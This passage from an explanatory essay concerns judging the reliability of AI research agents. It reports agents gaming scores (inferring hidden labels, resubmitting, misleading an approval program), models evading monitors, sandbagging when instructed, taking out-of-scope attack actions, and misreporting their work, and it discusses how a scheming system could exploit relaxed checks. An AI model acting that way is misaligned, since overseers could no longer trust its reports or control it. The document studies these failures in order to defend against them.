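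The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered. If the weak model got 60% of answers right, and the strong model would get 80% right after training on correct answers, a method that brought the strong model to 75% would score 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, which took 800 hours of combined agent time and cost about $18,000.

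All of this was on one task, predicting which of two chat answers people prefer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how the agents' two best methods did on other tasks. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics. It scored 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

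When the researchers tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the method gained half a percentage point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested this way. Wen and colleagues suspect that they set up the trial badly. One trial isn't enough to show why the method failed, but the agents' score on small models clearly didn't reliably predict the result on a large one.

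The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model. Others worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers found and disqualified these entries. More worryingly, some shortcuts on mathematics and code also worked on the separate, harder test questions meant to expose them. A good result on new data, like the original score, can therefore come from either a sound method or a shortcut.

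The August experiment was designed to make shortcuts less useful. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, ten failures to reduce, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each team had up to 48 hours and three to five benchmarks per failure. A separate program scored the results and rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know there was an additional benchmark.

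The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. They beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also did better in almost all cases in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model draws another into difficult conversations. Methods that the agents had improved on only one benchmark, rather than several, didn't carry over.

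The agents also outscored 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. But the researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

In another trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version. The agent was trying to improve the model's Petri score, and its success was measured by that same score. The trial therefore shows that the agent can improve a Petri score, but not whether the resulting model is nearly as safe as the released one.

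After the runs, another copy of Opus 4.8 read the records of all 1,601 attempts and flagged 39 (2.4%) for cheating. The researchers excluded those 39. In 26, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it had copied a benchmark's format into the training data, and in eight, it had tried to mislead the program that approved proposals (some attempts involved more than one of these). Only one flagged attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

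The 2.4% figure includes only detected cheating, so it depends on the monitor's detection rate. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Chen and colleagues also say that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They had no benchmark for new or very rare failures, and didn't test whether the improvements survive further training.

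### Agents that had to judge their own research

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that had no score to improve. Each was the central question of an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days on each question and $3,000 for use of the model, plus a separate budget for computing. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

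The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The main failures were in judgement. The agent on the persona question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap". A specialist could have checked all of those experiments, found no mistake, and still been given a wrong conclusion.

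Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their data. The agents even gave up attractive claims that the results contradicted, but their honest reporting and sound engineering were not enough.

Opus 4.8 also ran the agents in the August experiment, so the same model did very well when a program could score each attempt and badly when it had to decide what would count as an answer. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including the agents' software and the standard they had to meet, but the results are consistent with the explanation that a system can be reliable on research that can be checked and much less reliable on research that cannot.

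The evidence from the two rejections is limited. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions their own way. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced similar failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

An AI reviewer in the set-up had rejected every draft through fifteen rounds of revision. It had raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, but the agents mostly answered by adding caveats. The rejections may reflect good judgement, but both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same perfect record. Kirgis and colleagues would need to include some good papers in the test to tell the difference.

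### Tests with hidden answers

The group needs questions on which its three explanations predict different results. The questions must require the kind of judgement that reviewers can't normally mark, but somebody must still know the answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of such questions.

One test would use research that people finished after the model's training data ended. The group could give the system the question, the data and the notes from halfway through such a project, ask what the results imply or what to do next, and compare its answers with what the researchers eventually found. Kirgis and colleagues ran a version of this test with unpublished papers, so that the agent couldn't look up the findings.

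Suppose the group puts together 20 questions of this kind and the error rates in the earlier table apply to them. A system that gets research right would answer 95% correctly, one that gets only checkable research right would answer 70% correctly, and one that produces what reviewers approve would answer 50% correctly. If the group's system answers 19 correctly, the probability that it gets research right in general rises from 33% to 97%, and the estimated chance of an error in an uncheckable output drops from 25% to about 6%. If it answers 14 correctly, the probability that it gets only checkable research right is about 94%. The group would learn more about the safety assessment from either result than from another 3,000 theorems.

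The other source is questions that specialists can mark but non-specialists can't. Non-specialists accept or reject the system's answers, and specialists then mark the same answers. Suppose the non-specialists accept 90% of the answers on both easy and hard questions, but the share that is actually right falls from 90% on the easy questions to 60% on the hard ones. Their approval no longer tracks correctness, as one would expect from a system that produces what reviewers approve. The same test can show whether splitting up a question, or having two agents argue about it, helps the non-specialists catch more wrong answers.

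For both tests, the group would need new projects for each model and would have to block web searches, because finished projects end up on the internet and in the training data of later models. The accepted answer may be wrong, particularly in a young field. The gap between a specialist and a non-specialist may also be a poor guide to the gap between a specialist and a much more capable system.

People were also able to find the answers to all of the questions, which is not true of the real safety assessment. A system might be reliable on questions that people can eventually settle and unreliable on the rest. Suppose the group splits its 33% equally between this explanation and a system that gets all research right. After 19 correct answers out of 20, each has a probability of about 49%, and no further question with a known answer can help the group tell them apart.

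## Judging whether the record carries over to a stronger model

Suppose the developer replaces the group's system with a stronger model, while the specialists, the checks and the kinds of problem stay the same. Before the new model has finished any work, the group has to decide how much to trust its first result.

### Keeping the old record or starting again

The group could treat the two models as one system and add the new model's outputs to the existing count. Laplace's rule would then give the new model's first output a 1/302 chance of containing an error. Littlewood and Strigini point out that such a forecast can be wrong because the old results happen to be unrepresentative of this kind of product, or because the new product is of a different kind. More outputs from the old model help only with the first problem. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure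 how similar two programs are, and measuring similarity is at least as hard for two language models trained in separate runs.

The group could instead discard the old record. Laplace's rule would then give the new model's first output a 50% chance of containing an error. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, is similarly strict and accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, object that this wastes useful evidence. Small changes rarely ruin a system, so a good record should still count as some evidence after one, even though the old results are no longer a sample of what the changed system will do.

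### Stating a belief that the new system is no worse

Some regulators already reason in between. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, turned this idea into a calculation:

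1. State what the old record supports about the old system's error rate.
2. State a probability c that the new system's error rate is no higher.
3. Among all the beliefs about the two systems that fit these statements, use the one that makes the new system look worst, given its own results so far.

The last step is conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method described earlier, applied to two systems at once.

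In the simplest case, the group knows that the old system's error rate is q. With probability c the new system is no worse, so at worst it has the same rate. With probability 1 − c it is worse, and nothing in the stated beliefs prevents it from being wrong every time. The chance of an error in its first output is therefore at most

c × q + (1 − c).

If q is 1/302 and c is 90%, this is 10.3%. Nearly all of that comes from the 10% chance that the record doesn't carry over, in which case the calculation assumes the new model is always wrong. A few correct outputs from the new model remove most of this risk, because a model that was always wrong couldn't have produced them.

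The group doesn't know q, but Littlewood and colleagues also give a formula for an assessor who has a full probability distribution over the old error rate. The table shows its results for the group's 300 outputs, starting from a uniform prior and again assuming perfect checks and independent errors.

| Clean outputs from the new model | Chance of an error in the next one, keeping the whole old record | With 90% belief in "no worse" and the worst case otherwise | Starting again |
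|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33% | 10.3% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.32% | 0.73% | 8.3% |
| 40 | 0.29% | 0.42% | 2.4% |
| 300 | 0.17% | 0.22% | 0.33% |
| 3,000 | 0.03% | 0.09% | 0.03% |

The old record helps most when the new model has only a short one. After 40 clean outputs, the estimate is less than a fifth of what it would be if the group had started again. After 3,000, using the old record makes the estimate worse, because the worst-case estimate can never fall below 0.035%. In the worst case, the 10% doubt applies exactly where the old model was excellent, so the new model is worse whenever the old model's error rate was below 0.035%. Once the new model has 3,000 clean outputs, the group would do better to rely on that model's own results, although the last column is not a worst case and so looks a little too favourable.

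Littlewood and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. In one of their examples, an assessor who was 90% confident that the new system was no worse than the old one needed 100,000 clean demands to support a failure rate of about one in 8,800. An ordinary 99% bound that ignored the old system required only 40,394 for the same rate. When the assessor was certain that the new system was no worse, 100,000 clean demands supported a rate of about one in 38,000, while the ordinary bound required 175,000 to support that rate.

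### Why even certain improvement needs care

Littlewood and colleagues show that, even when someone is certain the new system is no worse than the old one, using the old system's probabilities as the prior for the new one becomes too optimistic once the new system has passed some tests. In the example with complete certainty, this method puts the failure rate after 100,000 demands without a failure at about one in 112,000, a third of the worst-case figure.

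An improvement can turn a terrible system into a mediocre one, which could pass a long test and still fail too often. Clean results are therefore less reassuring about a system that developers may have improved just enough to pass. The shortcut of treating the new system as only as reliable as the old one misses this possibility. It assumes that if the old system was terrible, the new one is too, and a long clean test all but rules out a terrible system.

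A longer record for the old system can also increase the amount of testing that the worst-case analysis requires of the new one. Salako and colleagues calculated how far a self-driving car would have to drive in a new city to show, with 95% confidence, that it causes at most one death per 100 million miles. Without a record from another city, the answer was 75.5 million miles. A very short record from the old city raised that number, but it mostly fell as the record grew from about 10 million to 1 billion miles. With still longer records, it rose again without limit, because the worst case includes the possibility that a car which is extremely safe in one city just misses the target in the next. They expect readers to reject that possibility as absurd, but an assessor who wants to exclude it has to add a reason to the stated beliefs.

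### How many new cases the old ones replace

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much new evidence an old record can replace. They consider a self-driving car that has operated without failure in winter and now has to operate in summer in the same city. They justify a 90% belief that summer is no worse by noting that difficult situations make up 14% of the car's driving in winter and 9% in summer. They also assume an 80% chance, for each season, that the car fails in at most one driving situation out of 10,000. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter cases replace about 120 summer ones.

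At that rate, the group's 300 outputs would replace 36 outputs from the new model. But the rate depends on the chosen probabilities, and in the example the setting changes while the car stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself to future work on this framework. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites earlier studies that did extend the general method to vehicles that change.

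The figures may also be too favourable. With 1,000 winter cases and 200 summer ones, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a minimum confidence of 89.9% that the car fails in at most one summer case out of 1,000. The following beliefs satisfy all their stated conditions:

- a 70% chance that the car fails once in 10,000 cases in both seasons;
- a 10% chance that it never fails in winter and fails slightly more than once in 1,000 cases in summer;
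- a 10% chance that it fails slightly more than once in 1,000 cases in both seasons;
- a 10% chance that it always fails in winter and never in summer.

Bayes' theorem then gives a confidence of only 84.7%, so 89.9% can't be the minimum. The paper omits the proof that would explain the difference.

### What could justify the belief

Everything now depends on c, and Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence for it. Developers may have built the new system with better methods, removed known faults from the old one, or added an independent safety device that can stop the system. An added device gives the strongest argument, because the new system should then fail only where the old one would have failed too. Better methods give a weaker argument because they improve products only on average. The new system could still be worse than the old one if the better process produced an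 unusually bad result or the worse process an unusually good one.

A new language model usually falls into the weaker category. Its developer can say the training methods have improved, but retraining may change the model's behaviour on any problem. The group would have a stronger argument if it kept the old model and had Lean check more of its proofs.

Past replacements can help estimate c. If the group has seen eight earlier replacements and none made its kind of work less reliable, Laplace's rule gives a 9/10 chance that the ninth won't either. This assumes that the replacements are comparable and that the group would have noticed a decline. It can't detect a decline by comparing two clean records.

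Greater ability can also support the belief. In the earlier example, a system failed to solve 60 of 100 hard problems and falsely claimed success on 29% of those, so 30% of its finished outputs were wrong. Suppose a successor fails on only 30 of the 100. If it makes false claims at the same rate, 11% of its finished outputs will be wrong. Even if it claimed success every time it failed, that figure would be 30%, no higher than the old model's. On easy problems, which the old model nearly always solved, greater ability can reduce errors only slightly, and a greater tendency to make false claims could easily outweigh that improvement. The group also loses the benefit if it uses the stronger model for harder problems.

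### Newer models that behaved worse

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 to succeed GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope and harder to manipulate with hidden instructions.

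But Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. It had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers, and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide something, so they are better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it usually does.

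A group that reads such reasoning to check outputs could therefore have a better model but catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose the error rate falls from 2% to 1% while the detection rate falls from 60% to 20%. In 1,000 outputs from the old model, reviewers find 12 errors and miss 8. In 1,000 outputs from the new one, they find 2 and still miss 8. Anyone reading the log would see a sixfold improvement, even though just as many errors got through. The group can't infer the detection rate from a belief that the new model is no worse, so it has to measure that rate again for each model.

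Different tests can also give conflicting results about which model is worse. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, gave three OpenAI models simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports how often each model completed an attack that its instructions did not allow, against software suppliers. GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%. Astra sometimes recognised that an action was outside the permitted scope and took it anyway. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the models may have realised that the targets were simulated. The figures count completed attacks, so part of the increase could come from greater skill. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a general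 claim that Astra stays within its limits better than Sol.

The clearest recent case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved after internal tests. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but does not name them. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that in some tests the model misreported what it had done. A research system with that fault might describe an experiment it never ran, and a reviewer could miss this in an otherwise convincing paper.

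Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the same model had also become less inclined to give up when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A group that measured only how many problems the model solved might have welcomed it as an upgrade.

OpenAI did catch the problem before release, which is a reason to be more confident in models that developers release than in those they only train. These tests make it hard to defend a c close to 100%, but because none of them measured errors in research outputs, they don't show whether 90% is right for the group's own kind of work.

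### How quickly a record goes out of date

Epoch AI found that a model stays at the top of its capability index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, for a median of about seven weeks. At 300 outputs a year, the group would collect only about 40 in that time. With perfect checks, 40 clean outputs give a 95% upper bound of 7.2% on the error rate, compared with 1% for 300. Later use would provide even less evidence. If half of the hidden errors surface each year, as assumed earlier, the 40 outputs would count as about two fully tested ones.

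The group doesn't have to switch whenever a better model appears. The old model's record remains valid for the same kind of work as long as the developer keeps offering that model unchanged. But a group that stays with the old model gives up the new one's abilities, and the developer can still withdraw the old one. If the next leading model comes from another company, the group also has less reason to think that the two models have much in common.

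A group that always uses the newest model will rely mostly on the records of earlier models, and these become weaker evidence with each replacement. If each of three replacements has an independent 90% chance of being at least as good as the model before it, the chance that all three are is about 73%. The third replacement could still be as good as the original if one replacement was worse and another was better, but the group couldn't count on that. The group can slow this weakening by checking enough of each new model's early outputs to give it a record of its own.

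### A chain of handovers

In the plan to hand over alignment research, each new agent helps to assess the next one, so a wrong judgement can affect every later step. Suppose that each handover has a 95% chance of being judged rightly, provided that all the earlier ones were. The chance that ten in a row are right is then

0.95^10 = 0.60.

If assessors have a 95% chance of being right about each handover to a new agent, and their errors are independent, they have a 36% chance of being right about all of twenty handovers. To have a 95% chance of being right about all of ten, they would need a 99.5% chance of being right about each one. If a new agent took over every seven weeks, ten handovers would take about 16 months.

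A wrong judgement here means that the developer deploys an unsafe agent believing it is safe. For example, if one successor in five is unsafe and the assessment misses a quarter of those, this happens in 5% of handovers. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish this from a known failure, where researchers can't find a way to make the next agent safe. The researchers can then stop, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A more cautious assessment would stop the chain of successors more often and let fewer unsafe agents through.

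The 60% figure changes if 95% is only the average chance for each handover and the judgements share a method. If the method is either sound every time or flawed every time, the chance that all ten judgements are right is 95%. If the mistakes never coincide, it is only 50%. A shared method can therefore make an unbroken chain more likely, but if it is flawed, it fails at every handover and no later assessment will reveal the problem.

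### Whether small steps make later handovers safer

Supporters of the plan can reply that the chance of a mistake need not stay at 5%. If each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, assessors can reuse methods that worked before and improve them as they go. Whether the chance of a mistake rises or falls over time matters more than the first few handovers. Suppose it starts at 5% and halves at each handover. The probability that all ten handovers are right is then about 90%, and adding more hardly lowers it. But if the chance of a mistake grows by a fifth each time, because more capable agents are harder to assess, the probability that all ten are right falls to 24%.

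Littlewood and Strigini examined the same reply in conventional engineering, where small improvements have produced very reliable products. This requires engineers to redesign one weak part at a time, test it separately, and use a simple model of the whole product to confirm that improving the part improves the product. They must also leave each version in use long enough to collect a convincing record before changing it again.

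This can fail even in machines, since reinforcing one part of a structure can shift the strain to another part not built for it. Complex software can also reach a point where further repairs no longer help on average. Littlewood and Strigini therefore ask designers to keep the interactions between parts simple and well understood, for example by separating safety monitors from the systems they watch.

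Language models meet few of these conditions. Developers can't improve them one part at a time, and seven weeks is too short for a convincing record. The steps may not be small either. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' concerns about Astra's reported use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning. Assessors could then see much less of how a new model reasons, even if it scored only slightly higher than the previous one.

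Bowkis and colleagues note that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch because the models state their intentions in their reasoning or act in obviously deceptive ways. Methods that catch it now may fail on a later agent that does neither. Assessors' experience from earlier handovers would then be least useful for the agents that are most important to assess correctly.

Successful handovers do provide some evidence that the next one will succeed. Littlewood and Strigini applied Laplace's rule to development methods in this way. Under the rule, the next handover has a 95% chance of success only after 18 successes in a row, and the chance that the next ten all succeed is then 19/29, or about 66%. At seven weeks each, those 18 handovers would take almost two and a half years. Any handover that produced an unsafe agent without anyone noticing would also count as a success.

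## Deciding how much checking to keep

Checking only some outputs of a given kind makes sense because the group doesn't know its system's error rate, and the rate can rise without warning. The group uses the outputs it checks to learn whether it can keep skipping the rest. If the rate were known and constant, each check would take the same effort and prevent the same average loss, so the group should check either all of the outputs or none.

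### Dodge's sampling plan

Factories had this problem long before AI. In 1943 Harold Dodge, a founder of statistical quality control, published a plan for goods that come off a production line one at a time. Shankar and Mohapatra (1994), in *GERT Analysis of Dodge's CSP-1 Continuous Sampling Plan*, set out his steps:

1. Check every item until i items in a row are free of defects.
2. Then check only a fraction f of the items, chosen so that the sample is unbiased.
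3. At the first defect, go back to checking everything until i items in a row are clean again.
4. Correct or replace every defective item found.

Let p be the error rate, and assume for now that checks catch every error. A period of full checking then lasts (1 − (1 − p)^i)/(p(1 − p)^i) outputs on average, and the period of sampling after it lasts 1/(fp). The share of outputs checked in the long run is

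F = f/(f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i),

and the share that goes out wrong is p(1 − F).

With i = 100, f = 1/10 and an error rate of 1%, full checking lasts 173 outputs on average, and sampling lasts 1,000, of which reviewers check 100. Reviewers therefore check 273 of every 1,173 outputs, or 23%, and about 0.8% of all outputs go out wrong, a modest improvement on 1%. The plan is more useful as protection against a system whose error rate is higher than the group thinks.

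| True error rate | Checked, if checks catch every error | Go out wrong | Checked, if checks catch half | Go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.09% | 10% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% | 15% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.1% | 23% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% | 58% | 3.5% |
| 10% | almost 100% | 0.002% | 95% | 5.3% |

With perfect checks, the share of outputs released with errors never exceeds 1.1% in the long run, whatever the true error rate. This share peaks when the true error rate is about 2%. Above that rate, reviewers find errors so often that they spend most of their time on full checking.

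This guarantee fails when the detection rate d is 50%. Reviewers return to full checking only when they notice an error, so p × d replaces p in the formula for F, and the share of outputs that go out wrong becomes p(1 − dF). At an error rate of 1%, the group checks 15% of outputs instead of 23%. At an error rate of 10%, it checks nearly everything and still misses more than half of the errors.

Dodge also assumed a constant error rate. Lieberman's *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (1953) proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, though a different one. Hryniewicz's *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (2011) gives the new limit as (1 − f)/(1 + if), which is 8.2% here. The paper describes a process controlled by an "evil demon" who tries to outsmart the inspector. The demon delivers 100 correct outputs and, once sampling begins, makes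 every output wrong. On average, nine wrong outputs get through before a check catches the tenth and the demon goes back to delivering correct ones, so nine of every 110 outputs are undetected errors.

Critics call this unrealistic for a factory, but it is more realistic for an AI system that may be scheming and can tell when people have relaxed their checks. Even the 8.2% limit holds only if the system can't predict which outputs people will check, so the group should choose them at random instead of taking every tenth one.

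The number nine doesn't depend on the demon. At any constant error rate, the average number of errors that get through during sampling before a check catches one is

1/(fd) − 1.

If a group checks a randomly chosen fraction f of outputs, with f = 1/10, it will miss an average of 9 wrong outputs before catching one if its checks are perfect, and 19 if they catch half of all errors. The group can therefore choose f by deciding how many wrong outputs it could tolerate before it notices a problem.

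Returning to full checking takes at least 300 working days if each check takes three days and the system must produce 100 clean outputs in a row. Hryniewicz describes a less strict version from 1951, in which inspectors keep sampling after one defect and return to full checking only if they find another soon afterwards. Because this version reacts slowly to a sudden decline, a later one adds a check of the four items right after the defect. Under a stricter plan by Belyaev, each defect found during full checking adds another i items to those still to be checked. With i = 100, a system that errs once in 100 outputs or more often would eventually stay under full checking permanently.

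Such plans also work for clerical tasks. Girshick (1954) designed one for card punchers at the US Census Bureau, described in *A Sequential Inspection Plan for Quality Control*. Inspectors checked one item in 50 from the more accurate operators and one in 20 from the others. If they found 16 errors before checking 400 items, they inspected the next batch of work in full. This kept the average error rate after inspection below 3.8%, even if accuracy varied over time. Girshick also warned that inspectors who have to check everything often become careless. A research group might therefore catch more errors by checking a quarter of its outputs attentively than by skimming all of them.

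### Extending trust in stages

The group could also increase its reliance in steps, with each error-free period allowing more reliance in the next. The confidence horizon calculated earlier is the record so far multiplied by some factor k. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a company is 80% confident that its self-driving car has a very low accident rate, and wants a 90% chance of no accident in the next stage. This gives k = 3. One car drives for a month, then three cars drive for a month, then nine. The record is then 13 accident-free car-months and the horizon is 39 car-months, enough for nine cars to drive for 4.3 months.

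Growing volume shortens the horizon in calendar time, because the same amount of future work takes less time. If production rises steadily from zero, the total produced after a time t is proportional to t². The horizon h ends when the total reaches k + 1 times what it is now:

(t + h)² = (k + 1)t², so h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t.

With k = 5, a year without accidents supports about 1.45 more years instead of five.

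The group's horizon was 60 outputs (k = 0.2) for someone who gave faultlessness a prior probability of one half. At a constant 25 outputs a month, that horizon lasts 2.4 months. If production had grown steadily from zero over the past year, it would last about five weeks. If production doubled every three months, the horizon would last 24 days and would not lengthen over time, because the workload would grow as fast as the record.

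A sudden expansion has a similar effect. Bishop and colleagues calculate that a company with k = 5 and five years of steady growth has a horizon of 7.2 years, which drops to 4.5 if it quadruples its production rate. The horizon shrinks less if the increase is gradual. In another of their examples, it falls to 10 months after one large increase, but to 15.4 months if the company makes the same increase in two steps.

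For research, the horizon should be longer than the time it takes to find out whether the outputs were right. If half of the hidden errors surface in a year, later use will reveal very few of them within a five-week horizon. The group then has to check enough of the new outputs itself or slow production.

### Who bears the risk before the evidence exists

Philip Koopman, who works on self-driving car safety, rejects this way of building confidence. In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he argues that using accident-free testing to justify further testing exposes other road users to undue risk. He makes the same objection to arguments that a system is probably perfect and to the gradual release of updates. In his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he concludes that testing without a driver in the car is unsafe and that staged testing won't fix this. People are exposed to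 the risk before the evidence that would justify it is available.

Bishop and colleagues reply that a decision-maker can choose an acceptable level of risk in advance and keep each stage of deployment small enough to stay within it. They also expect a company to have grounds for confidence from simulations and closed test tracks before its cars use public roads. They see gradual deployment as the only sure way to collect evidence of safety.

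This answers the objection better for later stages than for the first. The first car has no driving record when it sets out, so the worst-case method guarantees only about an 80% chance of no accident, which is the company's prior confidence. The later 90% figure also depends on that prior. If the company's prior confidence is too high, neither figure reliably bounds the risk to other road users.

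Koopman proposes basing the stages instead on the safety case, the structured argument and evidence that the system is safe enough. According to Bishop and colleagues, he would keep estimating safety from early warning signs as well as accidents. For example, the group's argument might assume that its reviewers catch 60% of planted errors. If they catch only 40% in the next test, the group can reduce its reliance on the AI before a wrong output does any harm.

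The group can also check a proof or an analysis before anyone uses it, whereas a self-driving car's record comes from driving on roads shared with other people. The group can let the system produce more without relying on it more. Koopman's objection therefore matters most for outputs that nobody can check in advance and whose errors would harm outsiders.

### Evidence other than the record

If a proof has been machine-checked, a specialist hardly needs the AI's track record to judge whether the steps are valid. Machine checking doesn't establish whether the formal statement is the right one or whether the written explanation matches it, which was the problem with the September proof about fluid flow. The specialist should therefore spend their time on the definitions and the statement, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

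Independent replication helps with errors that several outputs share and errors that a reader can't see. Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong, the usual checks catch 60% of those, and a repeat with new code catches 70% of the rest. The checks cut the share of wrong outputs to 0.8%, and the repeat cuts it to 0.24%. A repeat won't reveal a mistaken assumption that both teams accept, but it can show that a result holds only under narrow conditions, as when Anthropic's researchers tried one of their agents' training methods on a larger model.

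Tests with planted errors, such as Litvak's, measure how well reviewers catch the kinds of errors that were planted. They don't measure how reliable the AI system is, or whether reviewers would catch kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant.

Knowing how the system reaches its answers helps even when nobody can check whether they are correct. People can read the system's written reasoning or study the activity inside the model. In the earlier example, the group thought there was a 17% chance that the system was one that produces what reviewers approve. If an investigation would expose such a system nine times in ten and finds nothing, the probability falls to 2%. If it would expose such a system only half the time, the probability falls to 9%. This evidence can weaken as models improve, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. It also offers little protection against honest mistakes like those in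 the two agent-written papers that reviewers rejected.

### When to reset or discount the record

Bishop and colleagues' calculations hold only while the system and its use stay the same, which is why engineers traditionally avoid changing safety-critical functions. A research group can't avoid change, so it should write down in advance which events affect the record, because after an error people are tempted to explain why it shouldn't count.

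| Event | What happens to the record | What the group checks next |
|---|---|---|
| A check finds an error that matters | The error stays in the count, even after a repair | Everything, until i outputs in a row are clean, and older outputs with the same cause |
| The system misreports what it did | Outputs accepted on the strength of its own reports no longer count | Those outputs again, from the raw data and logs |
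| The developer replaces or retrains the model | It counts only through a stated belief that the new model is no worse | At least the first 40 outputs |
| The tools, instructions or amount of human help change | The same, unless the group can show that the change is harmless | The first outputs after the change |
| The problems become harder or different | It starts from zero for the new kind | Every output of the new kind |
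| Reviewers catch fewer planted errors | Outputs since the last good test count for less | A sample of those outputs, in depth |
| Several outputs turn out to share a data set or theory | They count as little more than one output | The shared part |
| Somebody finds discarded runs or rejected outputs | The group recounts with them included | The reasons for discarding them |

Misreporting calls for a stronger response than an ordinary mistake. A wrong sign in one proof is weak evidence that unrelated outputs are wrong, but a system that has misreported its work once may have done so before without anyone noticing.

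The group may also not hear about every change, since a developer can update a model without renaming it. Rerunning a few old problems each month would reveal some of these updates.

### Output 301 at three levels of stakes

Lean already checks the steps of the proofs, so the colleague's proposal to skip a check concerns the other half of the record, 150 analyses and experiments with no known error. If errors are independent, Laplace's rule gives a 1/152 (0.7%) chance that the next check of the usual kind finds an error. If errors within a project have a correlation of 0.2, as in one of the earlier examples, the 150 outputs are equivalent to only about 26 independent ones, and the chance is 1/28 (3.6%). Reviewers catch about 60% of errors, so dividing these chances by 0.6 gives an estimated error rate between 1.1% and 6%, not counting kinds of error that nobody would notice.

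Suppose first that output 301 is a routine analysis. A wrong one wastes sixty days, and a check takes three. The check would save between 0.4 and 2.1 days on average, which is less than it takes, so the colleague is right as long as the problem is of a familiar kind and belongs to an existing project. The group should still check the first few outputs of each new project, because one bad definition could spoil all the later outputs.

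The group should also keep checking a random share of the routine work, and one in ten is too few for a group of this size. With 100 such outputs a year, ten checks would have only a 46% chance of revealing that the error rate had jumped to 10%. Checking one in four would raise that chance to 79%. The group therefore adopts Dodge's plan with f = 1/4 and i = 30, the latter so that a single error doesn't lead to a year of full checking. Output 301 is included in the random selection like the others.

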